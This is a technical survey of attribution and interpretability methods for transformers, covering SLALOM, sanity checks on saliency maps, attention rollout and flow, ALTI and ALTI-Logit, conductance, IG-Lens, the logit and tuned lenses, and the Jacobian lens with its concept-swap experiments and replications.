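Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers cannot represent an additive function of their input tokens unless it is constant or depends only on the first token. Their argument uses a prompt that repeats one token $n$ times. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so the head outputs an average of $n$ identical vectors, which is the same vector for every $n$. The MLP block and every later layer therefore get the same input however long the prompt is. The transformer's output stays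 constant, whereas an additive model's output would change by the token's weight $w$ with each copy. The result also covers weights that vary with a token's position.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which most real models have. With them, a transformer could in theory detect the length of the prompt and correct for it. Leemann and colleagues argue that the MLP block would then have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, which networks of reasonable size cannot do. They also tested unmodified models by generating texts from ten words with fixed weights and training several networks to predict labels based on the sum of those weights. When the test text repeated the word "perfect", a fully connected network added up the weights roughly correctly, but BERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output for any number of copies. Shapley values for these transformers were above the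 word's true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. Completeness makes this unavoidable, because $n$ identical tokens must split a total that hardly changes with $n$.

As a replacement, Leemann and colleagues propose a model with two numbers per token, called SLALOM. The value $v$ is the output the token would produce on its own, and the importance $s$ determines how much it counts in company:

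$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

A single score cannot represent both a token's value and its importance. Suppose "the" has value 1 and importance 0, while "awful" has value −2 and importance $\ln 3$. Together they get weights of ¼ and ¾, and the output is −1.25. On its own, "the" would give an output of 1, but next to "awful" it contributes only 0.25. Leemann and colleagues found that "the" had a positive value and very low importance in a real film review.

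The researchers fit SLALOM by running the model on many shortened or random texts. They then used each method's scores to predict how removing up to ten tokens from film reviews would change the output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the runner-up, AttnLRP. The advantage mostly disappeared when they used the scores only to rank tokens. In a test that adds the highest-ranked tokens first, SLALOM and SHAP tied at an average of 0.032 (lower is better), followed by AttnLRP at 0.041, integrated gradients at 0.502 and the gradient at 0.537. So an additive method can rank tokens usefully even if its scores do not predict the effect of removing them.

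SLALOM takes 2 to 4 seconds per text, compared with 0.02 seconds for AttnLRP and about 12 for SHAP. It is meant for models with attention and would be a poor choice for a linear model. It also scores each token separately, so it cannot score a phrase.

### Random weights as a control

Before these proofs, the best-known challenge to attribution was an experiment with image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In one test, they replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

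The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, because both methods multiply by the input. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, which a person judging the heatmaps by eye would have missed. The rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

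Later work gave more reason to doubt the test than to trust the methods. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network's heatmap may highlight it. They built tasks in which a correct heatmap had to look different from a random network's, for example by placing an espresso next to a baboon and making the espresso the right answer. Guided backpropagation also passed the test on these tasks. They still held that an explanation must depend on the model, but concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

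Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test can favour the wrong attribution methods. Pure noise scores very well, because two noisy heatmaps never resemble each other. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the test, but were clearly better at predicting how covering parts of the image changes the network's output. In a network whose blocks add their output to their input, as a transformer's do, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were still correlated, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same.

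Sarpong and Commey now treat the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. Researchers have also applied the idea to methods for analysing a network's internals. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar automatic interpretability scores for features from trained and randomised models.

### Which tokens mattered

Much of this criticism concerns uses beyond the original question of which tokens were most relevant to a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) defends input scores for that question. Many researchers at the time were using attention weights instead, since a model produces them anyway and they give one number per token. But an attention weight belongs to one head in one layer, whereas an input score covers the whole computation from the tokens to the output. The paper finds no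 compelling reason to prefer attention for this purpose.

The subject–verb benchmark by Arras and colleagues tests this use. It contains 29,000 samples of natural text in which a parser identified the subject of each verb. The researchers explained only the model's correct predictions. The table covers all six models and again gives the percentage of cases with the subject among the top two tokens. "LRP" is the older version that treats attention weights as constants, and ALTI-Logit splits the logit into contributions from each layer.

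| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78 | 64 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 89 |
| LRP | 69 | 56 | 74 | 82 | 69 | 75 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 87 | 89 | 69 | 61 |
| Size of the gradient | 78 | 56 | 59 | 58 | 28 | 28 |
| Gradient times input | 29 | 21 | 26 | 32 | 37 | 38 |
| Random scores | 8 | 8 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 24 |

For every model, at least one method finds the subject far more often than chance. This is evidence that input scores can identify which inputs matter, but it is weaker evidence for any particular method. The size of the gradient ties for first place on BERT-base but is barely better than random on Llama. Someone with a new model and no known answers to check against could not tell from this table which method to trust.

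The benchmark also does not address the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. It left out SHAP and integrated gradients, the latter because nobody can tune its baseline and other settings without knowing the right answer. It also checks where the highest scores fall, not whether they predict the effect of changing the input.

The sizes of the scores are less convincing than their ranking. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP put only 39% of the positive relevance on the subject, compared with 13% for random scores. Arras and colleagues also tested the signs, counting a token as correct if the subject had a positive score and every other token had a zero or negative one. AttnLRP was right for 38% of tokens, and random scores for 50%. They concluded that the criterion was at fault, since the other words don't have to count against the verb.

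Small errors in the answer key also matter. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. On a measure of how highly it ranked the subject, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT2-small with those labels and 0.81 with the right ones.

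## Carrying attribution to layers inside the network

Token scores relate a transformer's input to its output but don't describe the steps in between. An obvious remedy is to compute scores at every layer, showing which positions contributed to each hidden state or how much each layer added to the prediction. The toy networks from earlier are a good test of such methods because we know every step inside them.

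### Attention weights

A transformer's attention weights describe how information moves between positions, and people often treat them as measures of each token's importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based scores. They also found that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions, which would make the learned weights only one explanation among many.

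Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the rest of the model. The alternative weights did poorly in a simple diagnostic that reused frozen attention weights, so the learned weights may carry information that the alternatives lack. This dispute was largely about recurrent networks, an older design, and about which inputs matter. For that question, *The elephant in the interpretability room* recommends input scores anyway.

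Attention weights alone are not enough to trace how information moves through a transformer's layers. If the vector that a head copies is close to zero, even a weight of 1 moves almost nothing. Also, in the upper layers, the state at the token "key" no longer represents "key" alone, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other tokens.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, addressed the first of these problems with integrated gradients. They scaled all the attention weights $A$ in one layer of BERT from zero to their actual values and collected the slope of the output $F$ for each weight:

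$$\text{Attr}(a_{ij}) = a_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial a_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

In their example, the weights on a separator token were large but their attributions were small. The highest attributions linked "don't" in one sentence to "I know" in the other, which fits the model's prediction that the sentences contradict each other. The scores also helped rank attention heads. On a task of this type, BERT was still about 60% accurate with only the top 10% of heads, compared with about 40% when the heads were ranked by a simpler gradient score.

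### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tackled the mixing of tokens. Their attention rollout takes each layer's matrix of attention weights $W$, averaged over heads, and combines it with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the content that each position keeps through the residual connection:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

The halves keep the sum of each row at 1. Multiplying the matrices from the current layer down to the first gives

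$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)} A^{(l-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of this product estimates how much of the state at position $i$ comes from each input token. Each entry sums over all paths through the layers from one token to position $i$, and each path contributes the product of its weights.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that can flow between a hidden state and a token. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 counts as 0.2 in rollout but 0.4 in flow, because the narrowest pipe sets the limit. Paths that share a pipe must also share its capacity.

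Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, for prompts like the one about the key. In the last layer, the rank correlation with occlusion scores was 0.29 for raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But the raw weights of the first layer reached 0.69, so rollout and flow improved on them by at most 0.02. In a DistilBERT model that classifies sentiment, the last layer's correlation with gradient scores was 0.14 or less for all three methods.

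Both methods also need a correction for models like GPT, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Early tokens therefore get more attention simply because more positions can attend to them.

Attention flow can be ambiguous when researchers solve a single flow problem for all tokens, because different splits among the tokens may achieve the same maximum total. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found that this happens often in practice and added a term to the problem that leaves only one solution. They also masked the highest-scoring tokens in five text classification datasets and measured the drop in the predicted probability. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five, and flow based on attention weights alone did worse than integrated gradients on all five. A version of flow that multiplied the attention weights by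 their gradients was the best method on four.

Rollout and flow ignore both the vectors that heads copy and the MLP blocks. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the parts of a layer outside attention can considerably affect how information mixes, and proposes a score that covers the whole layer. In the toy examples, Network C doubles $x_1$ inside the attention head, and Network A doubles it in an MLP block. In both networks, $x_1$ accounts for two thirds of the output, but rollout gives each token one half.

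### ALTI and ALTI-Logit

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) includes the copied vectors in the calculation, using a method called ALTI. If the attention weights and the normalisation layer's divisor are held constant, the attention block's output $y_i$ at position $i$ is a constant plus the sum of the vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each position $j$. The vector for position $i$ itself, $T_i(x_i)$, includes what the residual connection carries.

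ALTI gives each vector a share according to how close it is to the sum. Distances and lengths are sums of absolute coordinates, written $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

Suppose three positions supply the vectors (4, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), so the output is (4, 3). Its length is 7, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. By the same measure, the vectors' distances from the output are 1, 5 and 8. Subtracting these from 7 and replacing negative results with zero gives 6, 2 and 0, so the shares are ¾, ¼ and 0. The third vector points away from the output and gets no share, whereas a score based on length alone would give it some. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of shares across layers, as rollout does.

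In deletion tests on IMDB film reviews, removing the highest-scoring tokens lowered BERT's predicted probability by an average of 0.31 when ALTI scored the tokens, 0.21 with integrated gradients and 0.09 with rollout. ALTI also had the best results on the other datasets and models. These tests check only the token ranking, not whether the shares at each layer are right. ALTI stops at the last hidden state, so it doesn't show why the model chose one class over another.

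*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to the output with ALTI-Logit. A logit is a sum of what each block adds to it. ALTI-Logit splits each attention block's addition by the position it came from, then uses the ALTI shares to trace each part back to the input tokens. In the paper's example, the states at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up ½ of the first state and ¼ of the second, so its contribution is $10 \cdot ½ + 4 \cdot ¼ = 6$.

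The amounts that MLP blocks add at the last position stay separate, and each belongs to a layer but not to any token. The table shows the result for the toy networks, with the network's output in place of the logit. The cancelling network copies $x_1$ and then subtracts it in an MLP block.

| Network | True shares of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Rollout | ALTI | ALTI-Logit: $x_1$, $x_2$, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
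| A: copies, then doubles in the MLP | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1, 1 |
| B: doubles in the MLP, then copies | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅓ | 2, 1, 0 |
| C: doubles while copying | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅓ | 2, 1, 0 |
| Cancelling network | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1, −1 |

ALTI corrects the error for Network C but not for Network A. ALTI-Logit also gets the token scores for A wrong, but its MLP column shows the missing 1. ALTI-Logit shows the cancellation too, which is not visible in the input-token scores alone.

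In real language models, tracing contributions back to the tokens helps in some cases and hurts in others. Ferrando and colleagues ranked the tokens by score and calculated the mean reciprocal rank of the word that determines the grammar, which is 1 if that word always ranks first. For GPT-2 Small, tracing raised this average from 0.80 to 0.95 on sentences like "The grandfathers of Diana drink", where "grandfathers" determines the verb form. Tracing lowered it from 0.74 to 0.65 when the decisive word came directly before the prediction, as "these" does in "these children".

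The scores for individual layers have some independent support. When GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, ALTI-Logit assigns large contributions to that name in layers 10 and 11. An earlier study had used interventions to identify heads in these layers that raise or lower the name's logit. Ferrando and colleagues also found single units in MLP blocks that favour singular nouns after "this" or "that", so the MLP blocks, which ALTI-Logit doesn't trace, can matter for grammar.

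Like the older version of LRP, ALTI-Logit gives a token no credit for influencing where an attention head attends. Ferrando and colleagues ran no interventions of their own, and they recommend using the method alongside others for debugging. Arras and colleagues observed in a few examples on Llama that ALTI-Logit also assigns high importance to the special beginning-of-text token.

### Integrated gradients inside the network

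Integrated gradients can also score hidden units. As the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, every hidden unit $y$ changes too. *Conductance*, introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), measures how much of the change in the output passes through that unit:

$$\text{Cond}(y) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\, \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is the same as applying integrated gradients to the hidden layer along the path its values take as the input moves.

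By the chain rule, the conductances of the hidden states at all positions after any one layer add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In Networks A and B, for example, the total is 3 at the input, after layer 1 and after layer 2. Conductance therefore shows where the contribution is at each stage, as LRP does, but it doesn't split the output among the layers, so adding the totals for different layers counts the same 3 more than once.

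LIG, the method by Suzuki and colleagues, explains how each hidden state came about instead of explaining the output. It treats attention and the MLP as separate steps. For each head, it computes how much every position's state contributed to the distance between the head's output and its baseline value. It then computes how much each head contributed to the new state after the MLP. Both sets of scores are shares that add up to 1, and LIG combines them by multiplying along each route and adding over the heads:

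$$\text{share}(i \to j) = \sum_h \text{share}(i \to \text{head } h \text{ at } j) \cdot \text{share}(\text{head } h \to j)$$

If this split describes the layer well, it should agree with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer in one step. Suzuki and colleagues compared the two on 1,700 sentences with BERT-base, using the Euclidean distance between the lists of shares. (Moving 15% of the total from one token to another produces a distance of 0.21, and moving 54% produces 0.76.)

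The agreement depended on the baseline for the whole layer. Across the settings tested, the best distance was 0.214 when every position started from the state of the token to be explained, and 0.769 with a zero baseline. Changing the MLP baseline changed the distance by at most about 0.001. Suzuki and colleagues warn that distances for different whole-layer baselines are not directly comparable, because the baseline also affects the scale.

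The residual connection probably explains much of the gap. When position $j$ starts from its own state, that state doesn't change along the path, so its contribution to itself is zero. The whole-layer scores then omit what the residual connection carries forward, and so do the combined scores, which run only through the heads. With a zero baseline, the whole-layer scores include the residual contribution but the combined scores still don't. When the researchers used an estimate to restore the token's own contribution to the whole-layer scores, the best distance rose to 0.784. The low figure of 0.214 is therefore evidence that the two sets of scores agree on what a state receives from other positions, but not that they agree on the layer as a whole.

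As an illustration, Suzuki and colleagues plotted whole-layer scores for a single sentence about a firm's falling income. Early layers drew mostly on neighbouring words. Around layer 4, the phrase about the firm's drop drew increasingly on the distant "a decline of 19%", and in the last layers contributions were spread more evenly over the sentence. They used only BERT-base because the method takes a lot of computation, and they note that the straight path from the baseline may pass through states that the model never produces.

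LIG also does not measure how inputs affect the prediction. In the cancelling network, it correctly gives $x_1$ a share of the last position's state after layer 1, but that share is the same whether a later layer uses $x_1$ or removes it.

### Splitting a probability across layers

In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) asks which layers produce the probability of a model's predicted token. The method applies the same readout $f$ to each layer's hidden state at the position where the model makes the prediction. The readout contains no attention or MLP block, and computes the token's probability using only the model's final normalisation, unembedding matrix and softmax.

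IG-Lens connects the successive states by straight lines, beginning at a baseline state, which is an average over the sequence. It then applies integrated gradients to each line:

$$\text{IG}_l = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h^{(l-1)} + \alpha\,(h^{(l)} - h^{(l-1)})\big) \cdot \big(h^{(l)} - h^{(l-1)}\big)\, d\alpha$$

By completeness, each score equals the readout at the end of its line minus the readout at the start:

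$$\text{IG}_l = f(h^{(l)}) - f(h^{(l-1)})$$

When we add these differences over all layers up to the last layer $L$, every intermediate reading appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{IG}_l = f(h^{(L)}) - f(h^{(0)})$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the baseline state. The sum is exact for probabilities, whereas the usual split of a logit into contributions is no longer exact after softmax converts logits to probabilities.

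Nguyen's example is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answering "What is the capital of Vietnam?" with "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The model writes the city's name as two tokens, "H" and "anoi". For "anoi", the scores are:

| Step | Contribution to the probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline to layer 12 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Layer 13 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| Layer 14 | 0.180 | 0.220 |
| Layer 15 | 0.190 | 0.410 |
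| Layer 16 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The last layer adds more than half of the probability. For the word "capital" earlier in the answer, the probability has already reached 0.959 by layer 12, although layer 14 then lowers it by 0.081. The first row covers twelve layers because Nguyen chose to start there, and a different choice of layers would divide the total differently.

Applying the final readout to an intermediate state is an existing technique called the logit lens. Each IG-Lens score is therefore the difference between two successive logit-lens readings, and computing it doesn't require a gradient. Nguyen's default implementation does much the same. It evaluates the readout at several points on each line and adds up the changes, but the values at the intermediate points cancel, so the result is the same with 4 steps or 64. Nguyen criticises the logit lens as biased, but IG-Lens uses the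 same readings, so any bias in them also affects its scores.

The scores also omit a state's effects through later blocks. If the readout in the toy networks is the sum of the last position's two coordinates, it rises from 1 at the input to 3 after layer 2 in both networks. In Network B, layer 1 doubles $x_1$ at the first position, which leaves the readout at 1, so layer 1 scores zero. Yet without layer 1 the final readout would be only 2, because layer 2 would copy the undoubled value.

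The table compares the IG-Lens scores with the drop in output when one layer adds nothing. It also includes Shapley values computed with the layers as players.

| | A, layer 1 | A, layer 2 | A, sum | B, layer 1 | B, layer 2 | B, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-Lens | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss when the layer is removed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

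The two layers together raise the output by 2, but the losses add up to 3. Both losses include the part of the increase that needs both the copying and the doubling, so their sum counts that part twice, as occlusion scores do for a product. IG-Lens counts it once, for the layer where it becomes readable at the last position.

Nguyen concedes that a method can't give both an exact sum and the total effect of each layer, and chooses the sum. Shapley values partly avoid this trade-off because they add up to the right total and include effects through later layers. However, each layer's value is an average over different sets of active layers, not the result of any one intervention. The exact calculation also needs $2^{16}$ runs, or about 65,000, for a model with 16 layers.

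Splitting the logit into contributions from heads and MLP blocks also leaves out indirect effects, so Nguyen is wrong to recommend it to readers who want a layer's total effect. In Network B, the split would give the MLP block in layer 1 a score of zero, just as IG-Lens does.

Nguyen proposes to test whether the layers with high scores are the ones the prediction depends on by disabling or replacing individual layers. If the IG-Lens scores are right, interfering with layer 16 should lower the probability of "anoi" more than interfering with a layer that scored close to zero. The paper describes this test in its evaluation plan but reports no results from it.

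## Reading hidden states at each layer

Attribution scores for tokens, heads and layers don't describe what a hidden state contains. To find out, researchers translate the state into words or test it for a property they chose in advance.

The simplest translation is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist published in 2020 and on which IG-Lens relies. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the state after layer $l$, as if no further layers followed:

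$$\text{logit lens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

*U-Space* (2026) points out that applying the output layer directly to a hidden state assumes the remaining layers would pass that state on unchanged. Each block only adds to the state, so the assumption is reasonable near the end of the network, where few blocks remain, and poor near the start.

For each layer, the tuned lens learns a matrix and a constant vector that correct the hidden state. Training adjusts them to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The method therefore assumes that a good forecast of the output is also a good description of the state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. The logit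 lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network and mostly skipped the planet. In the first third of the network, the learned matrix hardly differed from the identity. Nearly all the improvement over the logit lens came from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

Probes are classifiers that researchers train on hidden states. They can detect properties that have no word in the vocabulary, but only those that someone thought to label. Most probes are linear, so researchers who use them assume that a weighted sum of the state's coordinates reveals the property. They also assume that the labels aren't correlated with something else, such as the wording of the examples. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) takes the poor performance of many probes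 on new benchmarks as a sign that this second assumption often fails.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the logit lens's identity with a measured average effect. Suppose the state at position $t$ after layer $l$ changes slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at position $t$ and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. For small changes, the Jacobian gives the size and direction of each alteration. The method averages these Jacobians into one matrix per layer:

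$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\ t' \ge t,\ \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}} \right]$$

The average runs over all source positions, the same and all later target positions, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and apply the usual readout:

$$\text{lens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_l\, h^{(l)})\big)$$

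The result is a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. Computing $J_l$ takes one backward pass per prompt for each coordinate of the state, but this is needed only once per model. Even with 10 prompts, the method gave better results than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general disposition to say a word with the use that this particular prompt makes of it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, gives an example. At the name "Michael Jordan", a model looks up both "basketball" and "Chicago" before the rest of the sentence determines what is needed. Strengthening "basketball" at that position changes the next words in a sentence about his sport, but may change little in a sentence about his city. Averaging the Jacobian over many texts cancels much of what is specific to any one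 of them and leaves the words that a direction in the state makes more likely across contexts, either immediately or later in the text.

The toy networks show how the two lenses differ. These networks are linear, so the Jacobian is the same for every input. The table covers the last position after layer 1, for $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The readout is the sum of the two coordinates, and the Jacobian is taken for the last position alone.

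| Network | State | Logit lens | What layer 2 does | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copies, then doubles | (1, 1) | 2 | doubles the first coordinate | 3 |
| C: doubles while copying | (2, 1) | 3 | nothing | 3 |
| Cancelling network | (1, 1) | 2 | removes the first coordinate | 1 |

Network A and the cancelling network have the same state, and only the Jacobian lens gives them different readings, because it includes what the later layers do. For the same reason, it gives Networks A and C the same reading although their states differ, a problem LRP also had. The real lens is more informative because it scores every vocabulary token instead of a single output, but it still describes a state by its typical effects.

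Reading hidden states at each layer can reveal steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list of words read from the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider". For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 needs to compute 21, then 42, then 49. The number 21 reaches the top of the list first, 42 roughly 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

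In Sonnet 4.5, the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Intermediate concepts appear between about 38% and 92% of its depth, and after that the lens mainly shows the next token. Typically, about 25 of the lens's word directions are active at once. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states beyond what random directions would, so the readout misses most of what a state contains.

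### Changing and removing what the lens finds

Each vocabulary token has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of $W_U J_l$. To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". They put the two directions into a matrix $V$, calculated how much of each the state contained, and swapped the amounts:

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V\,(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

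Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions that best fit the state. The swap exchanges these two amounts and leaves everything outside the two directions unchanged. For example, if the amounts are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", they become 0.5 and 3. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random alternative produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. If the concept swap worked because the direction for a concept such as "ant" already contains some of the direction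 for its answer, "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also found each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split the resulting direction into a part made of up to 25 lens directions, which carried roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 questions, they then swapped concepts along each part:

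| What the researchers swapped | New answer in first place |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens amounts held at their normal values | 6% |

So a small part of the representation had most of the effect, and the rest worked mainly by changing the lens part in later layers.

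The swaps were less reliable when one concept had to serve several purposes. For example, swapping France for China should change the capital, the language and the continent. Of 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readings before the swap, especially number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside these directions, or the directions for number tokens may not match the directions the model uses.

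In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active lens directions at each position in a band of layers, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, possibly because writing them down leaves fewer to hold internally.

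### The invited review and other tests

The outside reviewer was convinced that models store intermediate results in a shared format, and that the J-lens finds them better than the logit lens does. The reviewer's group had already reproduced the core results on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to fit the lens. The reviewer had no strong opinion on Anthropic's comparison of this format to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness.

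It also considers a rival explanation for the swaps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could combine a general "Frenchness" with a "capital city" direction in a single step, rather than identifying France first and then Paris. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should be about equally effective. The earlier effect of concept swaps in Sonnet 4.5 counts against this. But the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts in the Qwen reproduction, so the result may not hold for every model and question.

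The reviewer expects the J-lens to miss concepts that no single token names, and to produce many false positives. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the lens to longer expressions to address the first problem. Errors in the directions matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing a slightly wrong direction leaves some of the concept in place and disturbs something else. The reviewer recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them, and considers it a way to find a model's variables, not its algorithm. Seeing 21 and then 42 suggests an order of steps, but it doesn't show which heads and MLP blocks did the multiplication.

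Results on smaller models are mixed. In the middle layers of Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) detected suppressed knowledge on 25 prompts with the J-lens and on 21 with the logit lens. In the early layers, each lens found several cases that the other missed, which the paper interprets as noise. Deleting a direction made the answer worse in 3 of 25 cases, and the paper concludes that the J-lens is mainly useful for reading hidden states.

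*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Next-token recovery is a poor test for intermediate concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the J-lens worst at it, regard that as a strength. But in the GPT-2 tests the J-lens also did worse on words up to five tokens ahead, where it ought to have an advantage. The author, a self-described beginner, fitted it on only 30 to 150 sequences, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since 10 were enough on Sonnet 4.5. The method may work less well on small, old models. Its range is also in question, since Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) derive in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that its average over future outputs reduces to predictions of a few concepts over a short horizon.

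### LRP rules for the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the early layers contain nothing that words could express, or whether the J-lens fails to read them. In *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, Blank and colleagues (2026) suspected that the lens was failing. Its gradients must pass back through nearly the whole network to reach an early layer, so errors can accumulate.

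Their R-lens uses the same averaging and readout but changes the backward pass with three rules from LRP:

- The divisor in each normalisation layer counts as a constant, as in AttnLRP.
- The activation function in the MLP block, $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$, becomes multiplication by a constant. Its slope is then $\text{sigmoid}(z)$, without the extra term from the ordinary derivative.
- Where the MLP block multiplies two quantities, each receives half the relevance.

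Attention keeps its ordinary gradients, and the forward pass doesn't change.

At the word "sushi", the R-lens showed "Japan" in layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. At "Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" in layer 4 and the J-lens in layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

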